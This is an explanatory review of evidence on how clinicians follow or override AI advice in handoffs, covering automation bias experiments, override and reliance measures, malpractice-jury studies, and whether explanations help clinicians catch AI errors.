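# Handing cases from AI systems to clinicians: what the evidence shows about when it works

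## What is a handoff from an AI system to a clinician, and how can one tell whether it worked?

Hospitals, clinics and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks, watch vital signs and interview patients. Most of these systems leave some decisions to people. The handoff is the point at which a case, or one decision within it, passes from the AI to a doctor, nurse or other clinician. Research on handoffs covers what clinicians do next, when they are right to follow or reject the AI's output, and how the handoff affects patients and staff workload. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and from breast screening, so a result from one setting may not apply in another.

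In one such handoff, an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure arrived at the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told Adam Hart, the nurse looking after her, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were not keeping up and a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. An earlier account, Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*,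 reports instead that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids.

Hart believed that the change of treatment prevented a life-threatening complication, and on either account there was good reason to depart from the protocol. But nobody observed what the standard infusion would have done to this patient, and a single case doesn't show how often the alert was right about others. Judging a handoff requires deciding what to count and counting it over many cases.

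### Five forms of handoff

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, divides the field into three broad modes: AI as an assistant or second reader, AI that sorts or allocates cases, and AI that proposes something for a person to verify. A finer division into five forms is more useful for studying handoffs, because the clinician has a different task in each.

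| Form | Who acts first | What the clinician sees | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | The AI, or the clinician if the design asks for a first opinion | The case and the AI's answer, often with a score | The clinician |
| Deferral | The AI, which answers or abstains | On a deferred case, no answer, and sometimes a notice that the AI has abstained | The clinician on deferred cases; on the others, the AI or the clinician, depending on the design |
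| Triage | The AI, which sorts cases by risk or urgency | The case with a priority or risk label, if it reaches a clinician at all | The clinician, on the cases that someone reads |
| Alert | The AI, which monitors in the background | Nothing until the system raises a flag | The clinician, often under a protocol |
| Intake with a draft plan | The AI, which interviews the patient | A record of the interview and a proposed plan | The clinician who authorises or changes the plan |

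*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared AI advice with deferral in an experiment with 259 clinicians. An AI model estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, a chronic lung disease. The researchers compared decisions made without the AI, with its prediction on every case, and with only some of its predictions, after they had withheld a subset that could do harm. This last design is called selective prediction, and it shows the AI's answer only where it is likely to be reliable. In learning to defer, developers train the system itself to choose, case by case, between answering and passing the case to a person. Both designs usually rest on the assumption that clinicians will decide deferred cases as well as if no AI had been involved, and experiments can test whether they do.

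Deferral also has its own measure, coverage, which is the share of cases that the AI answers itself. In Utah, Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. In each group of medicines, physicians review the first 250 requests before any renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system involves a clinician only when its rules require one. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing data published by the broadcaster KUER, reports 2,317 refill requests from January through September. The AI completed fewer than 600, so coverage was below 26%.

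In triage, the AI influences a case before any clinician has formed a view. Stroke software, for example, can alert a specialist sooner to a likely blockage, and hospitals judge it by how quickly patients are transferred to a centre that can treat them. The clinician still makes the diagnosis, but the sorting determines who waits and, in some designs, whether a second person looks at all.

An alert can make it hard for clinicians to disagree, even when the decision is formally theirs. In Henderson, the flag triggered a protocol and a senior nurse told Hart to follow it, so Hart had to disobey a colleague to disagree with the alert. Strong and colleagues describe a wider mismatch between responsibility and control. Thirteen of the papers in their review hold that the clinician remains responsible, yet an AI built into the workflow can steer the clinician's attention and shift the threshold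 for acting before the clinician makes a decision.

When an AI interviews the patient and drafts a plan, the clinician usually reviews it after the conversation has ended, which is called asynchronous oversight. The closest parallel in the older literature is administrative work. In all 11 studies of administrative tasks in the same review, the AI produced a draft, such as a note or a billing code, for a person to check and sign. Specialists in one hospital-coding study treated the output as a "rough draft" and corrected it, keeping full responsibility themselves. The reviewers warn that such work can also become passive checking.

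### Trust is a belief, reliance is behaviour

Trust is a clinician's belief about how reliable the AI is, and reliance is what the clinician does with its advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it (rejecting or changing its recommendation) when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of 57 acute-care clinicians reported trusting AI for stable patients on a ward, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. A hospital could use such figures to guess where staff would welcome a system, but not to determine whether they relied on it appropriately, because questionnaires like this don't include cases with known correct answers.

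Trust scores do not predict reliance very well. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested its questionnaire on 146 participants whose first decision about how urgently a case needed care differed from the AI's. Their trust scores correlated with movement towards the AI's advice at r = 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Scores on an established survey of trust in automated systems had a weaker correlation, at r = 0.24.

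What clinicians believe about AI advice and what they do with it can also differ within a single experiment. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI recommendation, which was wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it before learning whether it was correct. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 of a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the group had some sense of which advice was worse. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and failed to accept 112 of 680 correct ones. The experiment shows that a lower trust score need not lead to a rejection, but the 50% is not an estimate of what happens on a ward, because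 the sample was small and came from a paid online panel, and few hospitals would deploy an AI that is wrong more often than right.

### Two clinicians with the same override rate

Evaluations should therefore measure clinicians' behaviour, but some measures of it are inadequate. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question on 100 cases and gets 20 wrong. Two clinicians each see all 100 answers and override 20.

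The first clinician overrides exactly the 20 wrong answers. Since the question has only two possible answers, each override corrects an error, and the clinician finishes with 100 correct. The second overrides 20 answers at random. One answer in five is wrong, so on average 4 of these overrides correct errors and the other 16 make right answers wrong. This clinician finishes with an average of 80 − 16 + 4 = 68 correct, fewer than the 80 the AI gets right alone.

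Both have an override rate of 20% and an agreement rate of 80%. If *k* is the number of overrides that reject a wrong AI answer, the final score is 80 + *k* − (20 − *k*), or 60 + 2*k*. Overriding raises the score only when *k* is above 10, meaning that more than half of the overrides reject wrong answers. With more than two possible answers, that share must be higher, because a clinician can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

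The same flaw affects any figure for agreement. Doctronic has said publicly that its results show 97% agreement with human doctors. This figure doesn't show who was right in the other 3%, or whether the doctors and the AI ever made the same mistake.

The example also shows why more trust is not always better. If both clinicians trusted the AI completely and stopped overriding it, both would score 80. The random overrider would gain 12 correct answers, and the careful one would lose 20. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a review of 45 studies. Clinicians at every level of experience may fail to spot wrong advice, so a general rise in trust can also lead them to accept more errors. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a conceptual paper, argues that this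 problem is easy to miss because few analysts consider both failures, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice, in the same evaluation. They call for more trust when clinicians reject the AI and patients suffer, and they examine the algorithm when clinicians accept its advice and errors follow.

Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026) question the idea of a right amount of trust in *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 publications. They ask who decides what level of trust is appropriate, and note that some scholars regard distrust of medical AI as healthy. They also describe people who rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. The objection is strongest for treatment choices, where there may be no single correct answer. Where a biopsy or later follow-up shows the correct answer, researchers can score reliance case by case without deciding how much anyone should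 trust the system.

A clinician who agrees with a correct AI answer might have reached it unaided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures that account for this by recording a first decision before the advice appears. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep the right answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a web-based experiment with dermatologists in which relative AI reliance was 10% (139 of 1,384 decisions) and relative self-reliance was 86% (487 of 569). The dermatologists rejected most of the advice that would have misled them, but also most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.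 A single override rate would have obscured this difference. Neither measure works for deferred cases, because the AI gives no advice on them. For those, clinicians' decisions have to be compared with the decisions of clinicians who decide the same cases without any AI.

### Outcomes that can show success

The simplest measure is final accuracy, the share of cases that the clinician gets right after the handoff. It should be compared with the accuracy of the clinician alone and of the AI alone. For example, if a clinician gets 60% of cases right unaided and 68% with the AI's advice, the advice has helped, but an AI that gets 80% right alone would still have done better.

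Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between types of error. A false negative means the clinician does not find a condition that is present, while a false positive means finding or treating one that is absent. If 10 patients in 100 have a cancer, a reader who calls every scan normal misses all ten but is right 90% of the time, the same accuracy as a reader who finds all ten and recalls ten healthy people for tests. Handoffs can change the balance between the two types of error, so a study should report them separately. It should also report how often clinicians went along with the AI when it was wrong, which is the usual sign of automation bias. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Karraz and Shahin use "automation bias" only when the AI gives advice, and propose the term "AI omission trust" for false reassurance from its silence.

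Whether a handoff worked also depends on what happens to the patient. A correct reading helps only if it changes care, and Strong and colleagues point out that better detection may achieve little if staffing, escalation routes or access to treatment stay the same. Data on complications, deaths and missed diagnoses that surface later are harder to collect than data on accuracy, but the system's purpose is to reduce these harms.

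Time saved on one task may not be time saved overall, because an AI can shorten one person's work and lengthen another's. The same review describes "hidden work": clinicians check outputs, settle disagreements with the system, deal with false positives and write down their reasons. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent named Sofiya calls patients before a heart procedure. Scientific American reports that the laboratory's director credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse there told the City Council that nurses must still check its work, so the net saving depends on how long those checks take.

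### What each kind of study can establish

In a vignette study, clinicians decide on written or simulated cases. The researchers know the right answers and can plant errors in the advice, as Choudhury and colleagues did. If they assign the conditions at random, they can also tell what caused a change in behaviour. But no patient is at risk, and participants don't have a full ward of patients waiting for them. Their error rate with planted mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to their error rate on a working day.

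Reader studies come closer to practice. Clinicians interpret real scans or recordings with and without the AI. Often the same clinicians read each case both ways, with a gap in between so that they forget it. These studies can measure accuracy, false positives, false negatives and reading time on a given set of cases. They cannot show how clinicians perform when their decisions affect patients, or whether patients live longer.

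Observational studies follow a system in use. They can record how often staff act on an alert, how long they take and what happens to patients afterwards. But it is hard to tell from them whether the system caused a change in outcomes. If deaths from sepsis fall after a hospital installs an alert, the hospital may also have hired nurses or changed its protocol that year. It may also be unclear which patients had the disease, since a patient whom nobody tested can have it undetected.

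A randomised trial in real care randomly assigns patients, clinicians or wards to care with or without the system, so a difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the system and the workflow around it. The trial may be too small to detect rare harms, and its result alone does not show why outcomes did or did not change. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgment and patient outcomes did not change, including a randomised trial on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children. Without a record of what the clinicians did, a reader might have blamed the algorithm for the lack of improvement.

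Evidence of this last kind is scarce. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Of these, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and 2 took place in real clinics. Twelve used a pretend AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Thirty-three studies measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions, but only 5 measured all three. Two recorded how often clinicians agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

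The larger review by Strong and colleagues has the same gaps. About 86% of its 140 studies reported a positive result on their chosen outcome, but the reviewers decline to treat this figure as an estimate of clinical benefit because the outcomes differ so much and many studies took place in controlled settings. Fifty-seven studies measured trust, 41 of them by self-report. Only 6 measured calibration, meaning whether trust or reliance tracked how often the AI was correct. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, 4 measured patient outcomes: a randomised trial in childhood asthma that counted flare-ups, a sepsis alert study that tracked deaths, and two studies of procedures, one of coronary imaging and one of brain surgery planning.

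## When do clinicians follow AI advice, and when do they override it?

Clinicians who think well of AI accept its advice more often, and so do clinicians who are unsure of their own answer. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 11 assessed clinicians' attitudes to AI beforehand, and in 10 of them those attitudes predicted how readily clinicians took the advice. Some of the 11 measured trust in technology, some measured self-confidence, and others compared how often clinicians took advice when researchers attributed it to a person or to an AI. None of the 11 tested whether a favourable attitude led to better decisions.

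Four of the five studies that compared attitudes found that experienced clinicians trust AI less on average. Five studies found that experts also agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, but another five found no clear relationship. Jackson and colleagues argue that this caution suits experts as a group, because people who do well unaided have the least to gain from advice. But experts can still make poor decisions in individual cases, since clinicians at every level can fail to notice when advice is wrong. Wrong advice made clinicians' performance worse in nine of ten studies.

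Clinicians' confidence in their own judgment on a given case also matters. In two of the reviewed studies, clinicians who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In another, clinicians did worse under time pressure when they worked alone, but when they had an AI, they relied on it and made up the loss. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of qualitative studies, describes clinicians so sure of their own judgment that they disregarded the AI's output completely.

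The evidence on difficult cases is mixed. Clinicians in the same qualitative review valued AI more for types of patients they had rarely treated. But in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants, most of them nurses, trusted the AI about half a point less on a seven-point scale when they found a case harder. An exploratory analysis found that their trust ratings distinguished right from wrong advice less well on harder cases, and better among people with more than ten years' experience. These results concern trust ratings, not decisions to accept or reject advice. It is also unclear whether difficulty lowered trust, because participants rated each case's difficulty on the same screen as the AI's recommendation, and a puzzling recommendation may have made the case seem harder.

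### Fit with a first impression

Clinicians who appear to follow AI advice have often already reached the same decision. When clinicians making treatment decisions in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* agreed with the AI, its information most often matched a plan they already had. They less often adopted the AI's plan without having formed their own. Interviews with dermatologists, general practitioners and skin-imaging staff in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* showed a similar pattern. Many used AI to validate a decision, but few used it to make one.

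When an AI confirms a clinician's assessment, it can raise the clinician's confidence without adding any evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, doctors training in radiology assessed mammograms, then saw an AI's output and could revise their assessments. Those who changed their rating gave varied reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

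Clinicians who see the AI's answer first can find it hard to revise that impression when later evidence contradicts it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians then treated a series of patients and saw results showing that both groups responded equally, but they still had trouble abandoning the AI's classification. In practice, overriding an AI often depends on learning from results in this way, because the evidence against a recommendation may emerge only after treatment has begun.

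### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next steps in care. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped make the system credible. The researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

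| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it, even among the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the field (Radiological Society of North America news report, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*). The least experienced radiologists were especially likely to follow an AI suggestion that was too high, which can send a healthy woman for further tests.

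The drops in accuracy probably overstate the damage from wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, and right advice may have raised the scores in the first column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. The system's error rate in the main set was also high, at 30%.

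A newer experiment, by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in *European Radiology*, included readings without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read the same 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced its answer. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's grades by one category, which made them wrong but plausible, and did not tell the radiologists.

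When the AI's altered grade appeared before the radiologist's own reading, the radiologist followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it appeared afterwards, radiologists gave up a correct first reading for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Heatmaps roughly halved both rates. With the AI's grade shown first and no heatmap, the least experienced readers followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, but the gap was only seven decisions out of 60, and each group had only two people. The results show that specialists sometimes abandon a correct reading, but the rates are a poor guide to how often such errors happen in screening, because half of the examinations had cancer and so many of the grades were wrong.

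Clinicians may read a case correctly but follow wrong AI advice when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, residents sometimes chose the right BI-RADS category when the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A study that scored only the category would have counted these cases as successful resistance to the AI.

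Immediate feedback did not stop participants in the mostly nurse sample from accepting wrong advice either. After each case, Choudhury and colleagues told them whether the recommendation had been right and awarded or deducted ten points. After four correct recommendations, the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. Participants kept accepting wrong advice about half the time, even after repeated feedback that the system made mistakes.

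### Rejecting correct advice

Rejecting good advice harms a patient as much as accepting bad advice if both lead to the same wrong diagnosis. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, doctors who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time. Two further studies show the harm caused by such resistance.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of all decisions, the AI was right but the endoscopist still gave a wrong answer. In 2%, a wrong AI answer led the endoscopist to change a correct judgment to an incorrect one. The first figure is eight times the second at least partly because the AI was right in about 85% of the decisions, which gave the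 endoscopists far more good advice to reject than bad advice to accept.

A fairer comparison uses only the decisions in which the advice could have changed the result. In those, endoscopists were only slightly more likely to follow correct advice than incorrect advice. When they were wrong without AI and the AI was right, they moved to the right answer in 86 of 240 cases (36%). When they were right without AI and the AI was wrong, they moved to the wrong answer in 20 of 70 (29%).

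With the AI's help, the endoscopists got about 74% of decisions right, compared with 69% without it. If they had adopted its answer every time, they would have got 85% right, a net gain of about 11 percentage points over their results with its help. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have corrected around 16% more cases, but this leaves out the 55 decisions in which the endoscopist was right and the AI wrong.

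Endoscopists who were asked why they had disregarded the AI often could give no specific reason beyond that it "did not feel right". The four experts were more confident than the non-experts, whether or not they were correct. They also switched to the AI's correct answer somewhat less often, in 28% of the cases they had got wrong, compared with 38% for non-experts. This difference is tentative because there were only four experts, but it fits the pattern in Jackson and colleagues' review.

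In a study of ear disease, the most senior doctors lost their lead in accuracy when all the clinicians used AI. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 images without AI and again three months later with it. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95% of the images.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
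|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it differed from their earlier diagnosis | 34.2% | 16.0% | 20.3% |
| Correct when they rejected it | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

The professors started well ahead of the senior residents but finished behind them. They rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as the residents did, and most of their rejections were mistakes. Across all 13 clinicians, the final diagnosis was correct in 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's answer. In most of the other 71, the AI had been right. When clinicians accepted an AI answer that differed from their own, 96% of the diagnoses were correct.

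These results limit the claim that experts are right to be cautious, because caution helps experts who are more accurate than the AI, and the professors were not. However, the study probably overstates the AI's accuracy, since Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two specialists had agreed, which may have removed the hardest cases. Some of the apparent rejections may also be ordinary inconsistency, since clinicians changed 33 correct diagnoses to wrong ones even though the AI agreed with their diagnoses from three months earlier.

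Junior clinicians had the most trouble judging which AI advice to follow in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which tested medical students and primary care physicians with a pretend AI that was right 86% of the time. The students had the highest rates of both following the AI when it was wrong and keeping their own wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, followed by the least experienced physicians.

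In practice, researchers can usually see whether clinicians agree with an AI, but not why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists who read scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists reported a clot in 84.1% of the scans that the AI had marked positive and no clot in 97.2% of those it had marked negative, so they disagreed with the AI far more often when it had marked a scan positive. However, the average radiologist diagnosed a clot in only about 12% of scans, so a competent reader who ignored the AI would also agree with most of its negatives.

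### A lower override rate with no clinicians involved

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) ran a language model on 6,689 old hospital records of patients with cardiovascular disease and used a formula to decide whether each of its diagnoses counted as overridden. Their paper, *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, reports that a new framework cut clinicians' override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, but no clinician accepted or rejected any diagnosis in the study.

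The formula combines three numbers. The first is the model's own rating of its confidence. The second measures how closely the wording of its diagnosis resembles the diagnosis in the patient's record, and the third rewards answers of 30 to 100 characters. The model also rates how clearly it has explained itself, which determines the weights and the passing score. For the clearest explanations the rule is:

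score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length

A diagnosis that scores below 0.55 counts as an override. Suppose the confidence value is 0.9, the similarity is 0.1 (the lowest the framework allows) and the length earns the full 1.0. The score is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.68, so the diagnosis passes although it barely resembles the one in the record. The rule also couldn't be used at the bedside in this form, because it needs the recorded diagnosis, which a clinician with a new patient is still trying to find.

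The figure of 87.64% came from earlier settings of the same system, and the rate fell as the researchers adjusted the scoring and thresholds. A passing score of zero would have reduced it to 0% without improving any diagnoses. Confident answers were rarely overridden largely because the formula gives confidence the largest weight in two of its three versions. Some of the printed counts are also wrong. For the most confident answers, the article gives an override rate of 1.7% but a count of 390 out of 2,298, which is 17%. Yu and colleagues say they plan to compare the framework with physicians' real overrides.

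Even if real clinicians had made the decisions, a fall in overrides could be good or bad. In the ear study, following the AI in all 104 rejected cases would have lost 33 correct diagnoses and gained about twice as many. But in the study of mostly nurses, participants responded correctly, by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, in 66% of cases. If they had accepted all the advice, they would have been correct in only 48%, because the AI was wrong more often than right.

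### Legal exposure

Clinicians may also follow the AI because overriding it could count against them in court. The experiments on this measure how other people judge a clinician, so any effect on clinicians' own decisions is an inference.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main radiology experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

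The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors judged it differently depending on the AI's answer. This gives radiologists a reason to accept a positive finding they doubt, because if they dismiss it and are wrong, the record will show that they were warned. Accepting such findings would probably lead to more false positives, though the experiment didn't measure this.

Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told about the AI's errors. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to one-third once they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI is always right. A hospital that can document its system's error rates may therefore give its radiologists some protection when they disagree with the AI.

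How a radiologist works with the AI also affects whether mock jurors blame the radiologist. Bernstein's group gave 282 of them a similar case in a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. However, a second reading takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying such a system. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal's news service, nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI has missed the abnormality.

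Legal scholars had worried that doctors would avoid AI treatment recommendations that depart from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a physician gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

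In the American ratings, a physician's decision scored about 0.4 of a point higher when it followed the AI's advice, whichever dose the physician chose. The standard dose scored 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the physician had overridden the AI to give it. The nonstandard dose scored 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when it had not. German physicians, the group from which German courts draw their experts, also judged an override of standard advice more harshly. They gave 6.03 to a colleague who accepted the AI's recommendation of the standard dose and 5.31 to one who rejected it.

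## Do explanations, confidence scores or the order of presentation help clinicians catch AI errors?

Clinicians follow wrong AI advice often enough that developers have looked for ways to make errors easier to spot. A system can explain its answer, state its confidence, or withhold the answer until the clinician has made a first judgement. In experiments, explanations have mostly made people more willing to follow advice and seldom helped them reject wrong advice. There is less evidence on confidence scores, and results on the order of presentation are mixed.

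### Explanations

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic visible so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether this review catches errors. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were. About half of the clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, while the others also saw a heatmap of the X-ray. Everyone saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

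Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps' apparent benefit with the biased model could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

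In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the marked area was bone and then conclude that the prediction was unreliable.

Heatmaps looked more useful in Pesapane's mammography experiment, but the readings with heatmaps always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

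Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. Xu, Hu and colleagues randomly assigned 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to one of four displays in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. One display showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others explained the prediction with a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text from a language model.

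The lay participants judged whether each of 12 skin lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions:

- When the AI was right, they raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone.
- When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone.

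Written explanations still worked better overall than the prediction alone, because the AI was right on five out of six images. If these effects stayed the same, showing only the prediction would work better for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 21 percentage points more often with it. The prediction alone helped them most and the written explanation least, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever display they saw.

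Xu and colleagues interpret this last result as resilience, but physicians who are right about one case in nine have few correct answers to lose. Adopting the AI's wrong answer does not lower their score on a case they would have got wrong anyway. The results of 320 medical students who did the same task are better evidence for the value of expertise. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

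In one study, radiologists benefited most when the AI explained its reasoning step by step. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from the language model GPT-4 as either a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step account of how the model reached one diagnosis. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group and 9.7 points higher than the list group.

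The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's. Where it gives a range, the rate depended on whether the model's explanation was correct.

| Output | Model's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 cases | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 cases (first choice) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
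| Step-by-step | 16 of 20 cases | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists identify its errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, since radiologists who saw the short answer rejected wrong diagnoses at least as often as those who saw the reasoning. The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning very closely, because they followed a right diagnosis in 94.0% of cases when the reasoning was faulty and in 90.8% when it was correct.

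Some of the advantage came from the model itself, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses more accurate. One more correct case in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the step-by-step and short-answer groups. The step-by-step group was still ahead after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the model's correctness, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

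### Why the results on explanations differ

Much of the disagreement about explanations disappears when results for correct and incorrect advice are considered separately. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside the clinical literature, explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

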